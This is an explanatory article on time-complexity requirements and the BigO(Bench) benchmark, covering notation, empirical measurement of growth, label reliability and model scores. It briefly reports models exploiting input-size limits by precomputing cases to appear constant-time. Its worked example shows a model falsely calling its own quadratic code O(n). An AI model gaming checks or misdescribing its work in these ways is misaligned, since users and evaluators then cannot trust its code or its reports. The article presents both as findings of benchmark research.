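# Time-complexity requirements that AI-generated code fails to meet

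## What a time-complexity requirement asks for

A time-complexity requirement limits how fast a program's running time may grow as its input grows. Such requirements are routine in algorithm design, programming contests and software engineering interviews, and people now give them to language models that write code. A program can return the right answer on every test and still break the requirement. Language models often write such programs, even though many models can explain the requirement and name the growth rate of finished code.

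Take the job of deciding whether a list contains the same item twice. One way is to compare every pair of items. Another is to go through the list once while keeping a set, a data structure that can be searched quickly, of the items already read. In Python the two programs look like this:

```python
def duplicate_by_pairs(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
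            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False

def duplicate_by_set(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

On a list of n different items the pairwise program makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, while the set program makes n lookups and n insertions. At n = 1,000 that is 499,500 comparisons against 2,000 set operations, and on a machine that does a hundred million simple steps a second nobody would notice the difference. At n = 1,000,000 it is 499,999,500,000 comparisons against 2,000,000 set operations: well over an hour against a fiftieth of a second. The list became a thousand times longer, the set program's work grew a thousandfold, and the pairwise program's work grew about a millionfold. (A set operation costs more than a comparison, and Python is slower than this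 imaginary machine, but neither fact alters the pattern.)

A complexity class describes how a program's running time or memory grows with input size, ignoring constant factors. The set program is linear, or O(n), and the pairwise program is quadratic, or O(n²).

### Big-O, big-Theta and big-Omega

The phrase "grows with the input" is exact only if the size of an input is defined. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the French institute Inria, tests whether language models can write code of a requested complexity. By default, it measures a list or string by its length, a set or dictionary by its number of entries, and an integer by its value. A list of strings can grow by holding more strings or longer ones, and "linear time" means something different in each case. Measuring size in total bits does not help much, because many inputs with the same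 number of bits take very different amounts of time to process.

Inputs of the same size can also require different numbers of steps. If the first two items of a million-item list are equal, the pairwise program stops after one comparison. Its worst case, the input of a given size that takes the most steps, is a list without duplicates. Insertion sort takes about n steps on a list that is already in order and about n² on a reversed one. Calculating an average requires an assumption about how often each input occurs, and Chambon and colleagues point out that the result depends on that assumption: quicksort takes on the order of n log n steps if random orderings dominate and n² if nearly sorted ones do. They use the worst case throughout, and the bounds in the rest of this discussion are also for the worst case.

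The set program is linear only on average. Python's official documentation page *Time complexity of operations on built-in types* gives the time for a membership test as O(n) for a list and O(1), or constant time, for a set, but the figure for sets is an average. If every item lands in the same slot of the set's internal table, each lookup takes O(n) and the whole program becomes quadratic. Someone who needs a guarantee can sort the list first, which Python does in O(n log n) even in the worst case, and then compare neighbours. Most programmers would still call the set program linear, and its running time will look linear in a test that uses ordinary inputs.

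Now write T(n) for the worst-case cost on inputs of size n, and h(n) for some simple growth function such as n or n². The notation has three parts:

- T(n) is O(h(n)), "big-O", if there are a constant c > 0 and a size n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·h(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- T(n) is Ω(h(n)), "big-Omega", if there are a constant c > 0 and a size n₀ such that T(n) ≥ c·h(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- T(n) is Θ(h(n)), "big-Theta", if both hold, each with its own constant.

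In *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, Knuth (1976) proposed that computer scientists adopt these definitions and suggested reading them aloud as "order at most", "order at least" and "order exactly". The pairwise program makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This count never exceeds ½·n², so the program is O(n²), with c = ½ and n₀ = 1. From n = 2 onwards, n − 1 is at least n/2, so the count is at least ¼·n². The program is therefore also Ω(n²), which makes it Θ(n²).

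The constant c makes fixed multipliers irrelevant, and n₀ does the same for small inputs. So 2n steps and 100n steps are both O(n), and n² + n is O(n²) because n² grows faster than n. A requirement in this notation therefore limits how the number of steps grows with input size, not how many seconds the program takes. A program that takes 100n steps is in a better class than one that takes n² steps, even though it is slower on every input shorter than 100 items.

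A time-complexity bound specifies which inputs it covers and whether it limits their running time from above or below. These two choices are independent, but many programmers learn that big-O means the worst case and big-Omega the best case. A lower bound can also apply to the worst case. For example, any comparison sort needs Ω(n log n) comparisons in the worst case, so neither a person nor a model can write one that always runs in O(n) time. A fair test must therefore ask for something feasible. Chambon and colleagues ensure this by taking the complexity classes they request for each problem from working programs that people had already submitted for it.

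The definitions also apply to memory if T(n) stands for memory instead of time. The ranking of the two programs in the duplicate example then reverses, because the set program may have to store all n items, which takes O(n) extra memory, whereas the pairwise program needs only two counters, which take O(1). Chambon and colleagues measure extra memory as the peak memory a program allocates while running, excluding the space the input occupies.

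Some programs need two variables to describe their time complexity. One example is finding an item common to two lists of lengths n and m. Comparing every item in one list with every item in the other takes O(n × m) time, but putting one list into a set and looking up the other's items in it takes O(n + m). The standard case is a graph, which is a network of points joined by links. A full traversal of a graph with n points and m links takes O(n + m), and neither term can be dropped. The traversal looks linear in n on sparse graphs, where m stays close to n, and quadratic on dense ones, where m approaches n². Chambon and colleagues remark that neither answer is wrong, but only the two-variable label describes the program.

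### Upper bounds and tight bounds

A program that runs in O(n) meets a requirement of O(n²), because the requirement is an upper bound, a growth rate that the program must not exceed. If the program's running time stays below c·n, it also stays below c·n². The same program would fail a test that checks for a tight bound of Θ(n²), because a tight bound is the growth rate the program actually has, and this program's growth is linear.

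Everyday usage hides the difference, because programmers commonly write O for a tight bound on the worst case, for which the exact symbol would be Θ. An interview candidate asked for "the complexity of this function" is supposed to give one big-O expression, and "O(n²)" for the set program would count as a mistake, although it is true of typical inputs. Chambon and colleagues say that Knuth introduced Θ because people were already using O as though it were tight. In the letter itself, Knuth objects to a slightly different misuse, in which O stands in for a lower bound. He had seen writers reject a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)", which is not a good reason, since a method that takes at most n² steps might take far fewer.

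Chambon and colleagues deliberately follow the programmers' convention, so their prompts ask for the tightest possible upper bound. They want to ask models about complexity the way developers ask each other. They also need labels that rule out some answers. If any true upper bound were acceptable, a model could always answer O(n!), which grows faster than the running time of almost every program, and almost never be wrong.

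In the code-writing task, an attempt succeeds only if the program solves the problem and its measured complexity class matches the requested one, which is often not the best available. A model may be asked for an O(n²) solution to a problem that has a well-known O(n log n) one. The task includes slower classes deliberately, to test whether a model can choose between algorithms or has merely memorised the popular fast one. A failed program may therefore give wrong answers, be correct but too slow, or be correct but too fast, and few clients would reject a program for being too fast. A score against tight bounds measures control over complexity, so it does not directly show how often models deliver slow code.

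### Stated and implied bounds

The requirements so far have been stated bounds, such as "solve this in O(n log n)" in the prompt, but many requirements are not stated this way. A programming contest sets an implied bound by giving the largest input and a time limit, from which the contestant has to work out what growth rate will fit. A requirement can also come from comparison with a reference solution, a known good program for the same problem, when a judge requires new code to run about as fast.

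In a contest, the input size and time limit determine which time complexities are fast enough. Chambon and colleagues take a problem with n up to 3 × 10⁵ and a limit of one second. A quadratic program needs (3 × 10⁵)² = 9 × 10¹⁰ steps. At a hundred million steps a second, that takes fifteen minutes, and a machine ten times faster would still need a minute and a half. The base-2 logarithm of 3 × 10⁵ is about 18, so an n log n program needs about 5.5 million steps. At the slower speed, it finishes in around a twentieth of a second, well within the limit.

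A size limit restricts running time only when paired with a time limit, and even together the two do not quite specify a complexity class. With n up to 3 × 10⁵, a linear-time program passes as well as an n log n one. A program that takes n√n steps, about 1.6 × 10⁸ here, is right at the limit, and whether it passes depends on constant factors, the programming language and the judge's hardware, which big-O notation leaves out. If the limit on n is small enough, a quadratic program passes even when the contest's author had n log n in mind.

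If input size limits are taken literally, the question of time complexity becomes trivial: every program that halts runs in constant time, because the constant c can be the running time on the slowest permitted input. Chambon and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that some models reasoned this way when the problem description included the size limits, and that models asked to write code could exploit the limits by precomputing the finite set of cases. They now instruct the model to assume that inputs may grow indefinitely, and they test programs without a contest time limit. The benchmark therefore measures whether programs meet stated bounds, and its result for a program can differ from the original contest's.

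### How a model gets its task and its score

A language model receives its task as a text prompt, which usually describes the problem, sometimes gives examples of input and output, and states the time-complexity bound if there is one. The evaluators extract the program from the model's reply and run it on correctness tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a right answer should produce. Chambon and colleagues take their problems and tests from Code Contests, a public collection drawn mostly from the contest site Codeforces.

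Correctness tests check only a program's outputs, unless they also set a time limit. Both duplicate-finding programs pass any test that uses only short lists. The program synthesis score, which is the share of problems a model solves by passing such tests, therefore doesn't measure complexity. A compliant solution has to pass the tests and also meet the required bound, which needs a separate check. Chambon and colleagues check it by running the program on larger and larger inputs and fitting a curve to the times.

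Some of the models in these evaluations are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The training often rewards chains that end in a checkable success, such as code that passes its tests. The extra steps take a lot of computation. In the BigO(Bench) runs, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate that reasoning model) generated sixteen times as much text as Llama 4, a conventional model from Meta.

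A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. One attempt per problem would be a noisy measure, so evaluators draw several and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. Suppose they draw N answers and s of them succeed. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked from the N are all failures. With 20 answers, the number Chambon and colleagues use, and 2 successes among them, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 76%. The same model on the same problem can look hopeless or quite capable depending on k, so two pass@k scores are comparable only at the same k.

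BigO(Bench) counts a program in its code-writing task as a success only if it produces the right output and runs in the requested complexity class. It averages results over the classes of each problem, then over problems. If people have solved a problem in both O(n) and O(n²), a model that always writes a correct O(n) program, even when asked for O(n²), has a pass@1 of 50% on that problem.

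## How to tell whether a program meets a required bound

Correctness tests cannot settle whether a program meets a bound, because a bound on growth rate applies to every input size, including sizes that nobody will ever run. Most programmers start by reading the source and counting the loops, which works for the two duplicate finders above but fails on some ordinary code.

### Reading the source, or timing one run

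These two Python loops both join a list of n characters into one string:

```python
text = ""
for ch in chars:
    text += ch

text = ""
for ch in chars:
    previous = text
    text += ch
```

The first loop is linear in practice, and the second is quadratic. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, extends a string in place as long as nothing else refers to it, as in the first loop. In the second, `previous` still refers to the old string, so CPython has to copy the whole string at every `+=`, which adds up to 1 + 2 + … + n copied characters. Someone who only counts loops would call both linear, and someone who assumes that every `+=` makes a copy, because Python strings cannot change once created, would call both quadratic.

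Chambon and colleagues include this pair among several snippets that mislead readers. Another is breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. The textbook version takes O(n + m) time. If the programmer keeps the points waiting to be explored in a Python list and removes the first with `pop(0)`, Python shifts all the others along each time, and the search takes O(n² + m). A loop that computes a factorial also looks linear, but the product gains digits, so each multiplication takes longer than the last.

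Calls to other functions make reading even harder. A linear-time helper called inside a linear loop makes the program quadratic, and a reader can see this only by checking the helper's source. Programmers can misjudge even their own code. *SPEED* (Gulwani, Mehra and Chilimbi, 2009) describes a recursive tree function whose exponential running time surprised its developer. The function visited the left and right branches of a tree and then, under one condition, visited both again. Each level can therefore double the number of calls, and on a tree that is a single chain of n nodes, the function makes about 2ⁿ calls.

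Running the program against a time limit avoids these misreadings, but it measures the running time at only one input size. Suppose a program takes 0.64 seconds at n = 8,000 and the limit is one second. The program passes, but it could be linear, spending 80 microseconds on each item, or quadratic, spending 10 nanoseconds on each of n² = 64 million steps. At n = 80,000, the linear program would take 6.4 seconds and the quadratic one 64 seconds.

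### Measuring how the time grows

Several sizes are more informative than one. Here are invented running times, in milliseconds, for three programs:

| n | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 24 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 40 | 52 | 320 |

The simplest check is the doubling ratio, T(2n)/T(n). If the running time follows a power law, T(n) = c·nᵏ, then

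T(2n)/T(n) = c·(2n)ᵏ / (c·nᵏ) = 2ᵏ.

The constant c cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. Program A has a ratio of 2 at every step, so k = 1 and its running time grows linearly. Program C has a ratio of 4, so k = 2 and its running time grows quadratically.

Taking logarithms of both sides of T(n) = c·n^k gives log T(n) = log c + k·log n, so a log-log plot of T(n) against n is a straight line with slope k. From the first and last rows, the slope is log(T(8,000)/T(1,000)) / log 8, which is 1 for program A and 2 for program C.

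Program B has ratios of 2.20, 2.18 and 2.17 and a slope of 1.13. Its times follow n log n, which is not a power law. Its doubling ratio is 2 + 2/log₂ n, which falls towards 2 so slowly that it is still 2.10 at n = 1,000,000. Over the whole eightfold range, program B's time grows only 30% more than program A's, and ordinary disturbances can hide a gap of that size or create the appearance of one. A fixed start-up time of 2 milliseconds per run would change program B's ratios to 1.86, 2.00 and 2.08, making it look linear. A linear program can look like n log n if its data outgrow the processor's fast cache memory and each item takes longer to fetch.

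A curve can fit measurements from small inputs almost perfectly and still be wrong for larger ones. Trend-Prof, a profiler described in *Empirical Computational Complexity* (Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson, 2007), runs a program on inputs of many sizes and fits lines and power laws to the results. Goldsmith and his colleagues used it to count the comparisons made by the C language's standard sorting function, which should grow as n log n. The best power law, 1.5·n^1.16, followed the counts almost perfectly on arrays of up to 64,000 items. At four million items it predicted about 68 million comparisons, but the real count was about 43 million. The warning sign was that the residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the data, formed a hump when they should have looked random.

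Such gaps can be hard to see on a plot. In *CASET* (2024), a system for analysing students' programs from execution traces, n log n and quadratic curves fitted to merge sort data look nearly identical, although their mean squared errors differ by a factor of ten. Classifying by slope alone can also be too coarse. *SwiftSolve* (2025), in which language-model agents write and repair contest programs, uses slope thresholds with no category for n log n. Given clean data over at least a tenfold range of sizes, it would label a slope of 1.13 as O(n). It uses GPT-4.1 to choose from a list that includes O(n log n) only when the data look ambiguous, for instance because the slope lies between 1.3 and 1.7.

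This confusion matters only for some requirements. If the required upper bound is O(n log n), programs A and B both meet it, so there is no need to tell them apart. If the bound is O(n), or if a test requires a tight match, the verdict depends on that 30%.

### How BigO(Bench) measures a program

Chambon and colleagues automated this kind of measurement for Python programs and extended it to programs with several inputs. Their framework must first identify the inputs. A contest program reads raw text, perhaps a line with a number and then a line of integers, and lengthening that text without regard to its format would usually make the program crash. For each problem, a language model therefore writes code that splits the text into named arguments and can also turn them back into text, which should match the original exactly. The best model they tried, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, managed this for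 58.1% of problems within ten attempts, and further passes with different example solutions raised the share to 82%. The split also limits which bounds the framework can find. If it separates a graph into a number of points and a list of links, the framework can find O(n + m), but if it leaves the graph as a single argument, the bound can have only one variable.

Next, the framework enlarges the arguments using several methods, including random generation. Enlarging one argument at a time shows how the running time depends on each, and enlarging them together shows whether their sizes add or multiply in the running time. For example, the two earlier programs for finding an item common to lists of lengths n and m take O(n + m) and O(n × m) time. If only one list grows, both programs eventually show linear growth. If both lists double, the first program takes twice as long and the second takes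 four times as long.

The framework then runs the program on each enlarged input inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops faulty code from damaging anything else. A profiler records the running time, and `tracemalloc` records the memory use. The framework repeats its measurements to average out noise, which takes a lot of computation. Chambon and colleagues found that a single round of measurements needs a tenth as much and still reproduces 96.6% of their time labels.

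With the measurements in hand, the framework tries a fixed set of candidate growth functions. In the simplest case it takes a candidate h(n) and looks for the coefficient b that minimises

Σ (tᵢ − b·h(nᵢ))², with b ≥ 0,

where tᵢ is the time measured at size nᵢ. Some candidates are sums with several coefficients, and none of these may be negative. This is non-negative least squares, and program B shows why the restriction is useful. An unrestricted straight line a + b·n comes within 0.7 milliseconds of all four of its times, but only with a = −2.3, as if the program took less than no time on an empty input. Once a must be at least zero, the best line misses every point by more than a millisecond, while an n log n curve passes through all four.

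A more complicated formula can often fit random noise slightly better than the true one, so the framework penalizes complicated classes and picks the candidate with the smallest error after the penalty. It does this for every combination of enlarged arguments and enlargement method, then merges the results into one class for the whole program. The framework aims to find the worst case, so an enlargement method that triggers slow behaviour should outweigh one that doesn't. It also outputs the fitted coefficient, which Chambon and colleagues use to compare the speed of programs within the same class.

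The framework ignores the contest's limits on input size and running time. It grows inputs to as much as 3,000 times their original size, often far past what the contest allows, because a narrow range of sizes would make the curves harder to tell apart. It ignores time limits because they are noisy, and in contest datasets some are badly set for a given language, so copying the judge's verdict would add error that has little to do with growth. A time limit designed to exclude quadratic programs is also no use for judging a request for one. The framework does stop runs that go on too long, but only to save computing time. Programs therefore run under conditions they weren't written for, and code that implicitly relies on the contest's limits can fail.

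### How reliable the labels are

Chambon and colleagues compared the framework's labels with a human reviewer's on 125 programs for time and 125 for memory. The labels matched on 84% of the programs for time and 82% for memory. With samples this small, chance alone could shift either figure by six or seven points. The benchmark's project page, Meta's *Can LLMs Generate Code with Controlled Time and Space Complexity?*, gives 92% and 84%, but those figures predate the paper's revision.

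A second check tested the framework's stability by running it 20 times on each of about 10,000 human-written programs. Its results were 91.9% consistent for running time and 89.1% consistent for memory. These programs were candidates for the test set, and Chambon and colleagues later removed the unstable ones. The framework returns no label for some programs, and on 4.5% of problems it fails for more than 90% of solutions.

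The third check used 12,800 programs that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had written for the code-writing task. The framework measured each program three times, and any two rounds gave the same class for about 97% of the programs. The most common disagreement, with 242 cases, was between O(n + m log m) and O(n log n + m), which differ only in which variable has the logarithmic factor. The second most common, with 114 cases, was between O(n) and O(n log n), as the arithmetic of program B would suggest. Another 69 cases were between O(n) and O(n²).

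The 97% figure measures how stable the labels are, not whether they are correct. A framework that always labeled a certain kind of n log n program as linear would be perfectly stable on those programs but wrong. For a single program, the relevant figure is therefore the agreement with humans, which implies an error about one time in six.

Comparisons between models are a separate question, because the same framework evaluates every model. To see whether wrong labels could change the models' ranking, Chambon and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels. In complexity prediction, where a model names the class of existing code, they altered the stored answers, so every model was scored against the same wrong answers. In complexity generation, where a model writes the code, they altered the measured results for each model separately. In some trials they replaced a class with a random one,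 and in others they moved it to the next slower or next faster class. The target error rate was 15% for prediction, close to the rate of disagreement with the human reviewer, and 3% for generation, to match the noise between reruns. They later repeated the generation trials at 15%.

Almost every model lost the same proportion of its score. With random errors at 15%, scores for predicting time complexity fell by about 14% of their value, so a model at 60% would drop to about 52%. In all but one trial, at most three of the 45 or 66 pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

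The exception was space-complexity prediction with the labels moved one step faster, where nine of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Most of the memory labels are O(n) or O(1), and this corruption turns many O(n) labels into O(1), so a model that had wrongly answered O(1) is now marked correct. Llama 4 Scout had made the largest share of its mistakes in this direction, and its score rose by 5% while the other eleven models' scores fell. The models in the middle of that ranking were within 2.4 points of one another before the corruption. Chambon and colleagues advise caution about the order of models on this task.

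The result supports the other rankings, but the trials spread the errors fairly evenly over the programs, whereas real errors may cluster around certain coding habits. Chambon and colleagues argue that any systematic bias in the framework is the same for every model. The framework's rules are the same for every model, but one model's programs may trigger a faulty rule more often than another's. Still, label noise accounts for little of the uncertainty in the generation scores. At the 3% rate, it adds a standard deviation of 0.07 points to the time scores, compared with 1.23 points from the choice of 311 problems.

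### What a measurement cannot show

A measured complexity class covers only the inputs that the framework tried. For example, random inputs practically never cause the collisions that make the set-based duplicate finder quadratic, but someone who knows that CPython computes a small integer's position in a set from its value can cause them deliberately. Chambon and colleagues accept that their label is a lower bound on the true worst case, because worse inputs may exist than the ones they generate. Measurements are therefore stronger evidence that a program fails a bound than that it meets one. If a program's time quadruples whenever its input doubles, over a wide range of sizes, there is good reason to reject it for an O(n) requirement. If the time only doubles, the program has met the requirement on the inputs tried, but a worse input may still exist.

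More runs cannot fully close this gap. McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, in *Searching for Big-Oh in the Data*, point out that no method for inferring growth from finite data can be right for every data set. The four sizes in the table above are enough to show why. The function

f(n) = 5 + [(n − 1,000)(n − 2,000)(n − 4,000)(n − 8,000)]²

equals exactly 5 at all four sizes, so it would pass for constant, yet it grows as n⁸. No sensible program behaves like this, but many programs do switch to another method at some size or run short of memory. Strictly speaking, an experiment can't refute a big-O claim either, since a defender can always say that the bad growth will stop at larger sizes. McGeoch and colleagues recommend testing a sharper claim, such as "this sort never needs more than 3n log n comparisons", which a single counterexample can refute. They also tried five simple rules for inferring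 a bound from data with little noise, and the answers were generally within a factor of about √n of the truth. That is far too loose to separate n from n log n.

The method is also limited by its set of candidate functions. A program whose growth is not in the set gets the nearest class that is. If the set lacked n√n, for example, a program with that growth would be labeled something like n log n or n², and readers could not tell from the label that the fit was approximate.

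Some time bounds are too close for any timing experiment to distinguish. A union-find structure, which tracks which items belong to the same group, can process m operations on n items in O(m·α(n)) time. The function α grows without limit but stays below 4 for every n that a computer could handle, so the difference from O(m) has no practical effect. However, a benchmark that requires an exact match between labels could still mark the textbook answer wrong.

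Static analysis derives a bound from the source without running it, so the bound holds for all inputs, not just those tested. SPEED, a tool by Gulwani and colleagues, adds counters to a program's loops, uses an automatic reasoning tool to find a simple formula that limits each counter, and combines the formulas into a bound for the whole program. However, it found a precise bound for only "more than half of the loops" its developers had seen in practice. For example, it fails on a loop that adds m to a counter until the counter passes n if the program establishes elsewhere that m is positive. Empirical estimators nearly always return an answer, but it applies only to inputs like those they ran. Chambon and colleagues report that the accuracy of one such tool from 2019, GuessCompx, ranged from 38% to 99% across five algorithms. Trend-Prof counts how often each block of code runs instead of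 timing it, which avoids noise from the machine but misses work done inside the interpreter or a library. In both string loops at the start of this section, the line `text += ch` runs exactly n times, so both would appear linear from a count of source lines, and it would take timing them to reveal that one is quadratic.

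## What it means for a model to describe a bound correctly

Timing can show that a program breaks a bound, but not whether the model that wrote it understood the bound. When people say that a model "knows" a bound, they may have any of four abilities in mind:

- repeating the requirement, in the same words or in others;
- labelling code that somebody else wrote with its complexity class;
- naming an algorithm that attains the bound;
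- stating the complexity of code that the model itself has just written.

A model can have some of these and lack others. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes repeated items from a list, keeps the rest in order and runs in O(n). The model replies, correctly, that the running time may grow only in proportion to the length of the list, and that one pass with a set of the items already seen will do the job. It then writes this function and adds that it runs in O(n):

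```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The function has no set. The test `x not in result` searches a list, so on n different items the function makes as many comparisons as the pairwise duplicate finder and is also quadratic. The model repeated the requirement and named a suitable algorithm, but it misdescribed its own code. If given the same function as someone else's work, with no mention of O(n), it might well label it O(n²).

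Most of the published evidence concerns labelling given code, or complexity prediction.

### The prediction task in BigO(Bench)

Chambon and colleagues show the model a contest problem and a correct Python solution submitted by a person, and ask only for the solution's worst-case big-O complexity. They instruct the model to allow for optimisations in the Python interpreter. A script then compares the answer with the complexity class that the timing framework measured. The script ignores differences in variable names, term order and notation, so O(m + n) matches O(n + m).

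The time-complexity test has 311 problems and 640 solutions in 11 classes, and the space-complexity test has 308 problems and 636 solutions in five. In both, O(n) is the most common class. Every problem has solutions in at least two classes, and given these totals, nearly all have exactly two solutions. A model therefore nearly always has to assign different growth rates to two programs that solve the same problem, so it can't get both right from the problem description alone.

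In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B correctly describes the bound of a human solution. The problem is to choose which of n segments on a number line to remove so that the others overlap as much as possible. The solution sorts the left and right endpoints, then checks once whether a certain pair of endpoints is in a list. The model works through the code line by line. It counts O(n) for reading the input, O(n log n) for each sort and O(n) for the check, because Python has to scan the list, and it answers O(n log n). The list check is the same operation that made `unique` too slow, but here it runs only once.

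The benchmark reports three scores. For this task, Pass@1 is the average share of correct labels. Best@1 counts only the most efficient class of each problem, and All@1 gives credit for a problem only if the model labels all its classes correctly. The baseline is a program that always answers O(n). These are its scores and those of ten of the 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in percent:

| | Time Pass@1 | Time Best@1 | Time All@1 | Space Pass@1 | Space Best@1 | Space All@1 |
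|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always O(n) | 39.5 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 64.2 | 75.4 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 56.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 63.1 | 74.5 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 54.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.3 | 70.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 58.3 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.8 | 69.2 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 62.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 58.5 | 68.2 | 34.9 | 45.6 | 63.4 | 12.6 |
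| o1-mini | 58.3 | 65.2 | 35.6 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 72.6 | 33.7 | 41.1 | 55.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 69.7 | 33.1 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4 | 70.8 | 32.8 | 44.6 | 54.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.7 | 66.3 | 23.0 | 37.4 | 58.8 | 5.2 |

The figures for o1-mini are optimistic, because it returned many empty answers and Chambon and colleagues left those out.

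DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B has the best scores for time. Its Best@1 is 75.4, but the baseline gets 68.5 simply because O(n) is the most efficient class for that share of the problems. Four of the 14 models score below the baseline on this measure. The slower programs are a better test. With two classes per problem, Pass@1 is the average of the scores on the faster and slower classes, so DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, with a Pass@1 of 64.2, must get about 2 × 64.2 − 75.4 = 53% of the slower programs right. The same calculation gives 10.5% for the baseline. The model's answers clearly depend on the code, although nearly half of them are wrong for the slower programs.

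Its All@1 of 41.4 seems to reveal a further weakness, but it mostly reflects the need for two right answers. If a model labels each program correctly with probability 0.642, and its errors on the two programs are independent, it labels both correctly with probability

0.642² ≈ 0.412,

and the measured figure is 0.414. Using the separate rates for faster and slower programs gives 0.754 × 0.53 ≈ 0.40, which is hardly different. For all 14 models, the square of Pass@1 is within about two and a half points of All@1. The main advantage of All@1 is that it reduces a constant answer to zero.

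The labels also lower the scores because they agree with a human reviewer only about 84% of the time. A model that always gave the reviewer's answer would have a Pass@1 of about 84, so a score of 64 is only about 20 points below what an expert would get.

Training a model to reason at length improves its labelling of time complexity less than its ability to write programs. DeepSeek made R1 Llama 70B by distilling R1 into Llama 3.3 70B. The distilled model solves 70.1% of contest problems, up from 43.4% for the original, but its Pass@1 for labelling time complexity is only 64.2, up from 58.2. Chambon and colleagues suspect that reasoning models generalise poorly to tasks that earned no reward in training. Small gaps in the table are weak evidence, though, because the choice of problems alone gives a time score a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

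### Labelling memory use

The results for space are much worse. Qwen3 32B has the best All@1, 15.1, and the best Pass@1, 47.7, which is only 2.3 points above the baseline. Twelve of the 14 models have a lower Pass@1 than a program that answers O(n) every time.

Squaring Pass@1 also overestimates All@1 for space complexity. It gives 22.8 for Qwen3 32B, against a measured 15.1, and 19.7 for DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, against 10.4. Models that get one program of a pair right are more likely to get the other wrong than their Pass@1 would suggest. This would happen if they often gave both programs the same label, as the baseline always does.

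Part of the difficulty is the convention for extra space. Under the prompt's convention, the input itself is excluded, but any work done on it after reading counts, as does everything the program prints. A program that keeps a single counter and prints n lines therefore uses O(n) extra space, whereas it would use O(1) under the usual textbook convention, which ignores output.

Chambon and colleagues report that reasoning models often misread this notion even though the prompt explains it, and they attribute this to overthinking. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is not a reasoning model, has an All@1 of 12.6, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, Nemotron-Ultra and o1-mini. However, the top-scoring model, Qwen3 32B, is a reasoning model. Reasoning models also do not simply overlook memory more often than the others. In an analysis of 12 models, answers one class too low made up 41% to 60% of each model's errors,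 and the reasoning models were near the bottom of that range.

### Changing the prompt

A low score could mean that the prompt was unclear, so Chambon and colleagues tried three other versions for time complexity. One asks for big-Theta in place of big-O. Another spells out that the answer must be a tight bound. The last sets out ten steps of analysis, such as listing the loops and giving the cost of each Python operation. They ran all the versions on QwQ 32B, an earlier reasoning model from the makers of Qwen3, and on Llama 3.3 70B:

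| Prompt | QwQ Best@1 | QwQ All@1 | Llama Best@1 | Llama All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original big-O | 72.2 | 40.3 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Big-Theta | 71.4 | 39.9 | 72.7 | 32.1 |
| Detailed big-O | 70.8 | 39.5 | 73.6 | 35.5 |
| Ten steps | 62.9 | 31.8 | 68.1 | 36.1 |

Changing the symbol barely changes QwQ's All@1, which goes from 40.3 to 39.9. The models seem to answer with a tight worst-case bound for either symbol, as most programmers would. In one common usage, big-Theta applies only if a program's best and worst cases grow at the same rate. Some of these questions would then have no answer, but there is no sign in the scores that this affected the models' responses.

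The ten steps helped Llama and hurt QwQ. Chambon and colleagues again attribute the harm to overthinking, but the wording of the steps could also explain it. Under the steps, the model must assume inputs chosen to cause the most work, such as ones that trigger hash collisions. A model that followed this instruction would label the set-based duplicate finder O(n²), but the framework would measure O(n) because it practically never triggers collisions, and the benchmark would mark the answer wrong. Best@1 fell for both models, which fits this explanation, since the most efficient class is usually O(n). QwQ may therefore have lost some points for analysis that was more accurate than the labels.

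Extra training brought only small gains on the task it targeted. Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8 on All@1 for time, and 33.6 with worked examples in the prompt. Training on about 20,000 solutions labelled for time raised the time score to 36.5 but cut the space score from 11.9 to 6.6. Training on space labels raised the space score to 14.0 but cut the time score from 33.8 to 9.0. A model that had learned to analyse programs better would be unlikely to get so much worse at the related task, so the training probably taught it which answers are common in each set.

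### Other collections and newer models

Researchers were collecting labelled programs before BigO(Bench). *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (2019) introduced CoRCoD, a set of 932 Java programs from Codeforces in five classes. Its annotators recorded only the order of growth, so a program that takes O(n × m) has the label O(n²). *TASTY* (2023) covered time and space complexity for programs in C++ and Python.

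*CodeComplex* (Baik, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these earlier sets, contains 4,900 Java and 4,900 Python programs in seven classes, from constant to exponential. Three annotators labelled each program independently and then settled their disagreements, with ChatGPT as a further check. Baik and colleagues deleted all comments from the code because a model could pick up clues from them. They also proposed a score that gives partial credit for answers close to the correct class. The classes are ordered by growth, and an answer d steps from the correct class earns max(1 − d/w, 0), where w is the window size in steps. With w = 2, calling a linear program n log n earns half a point.

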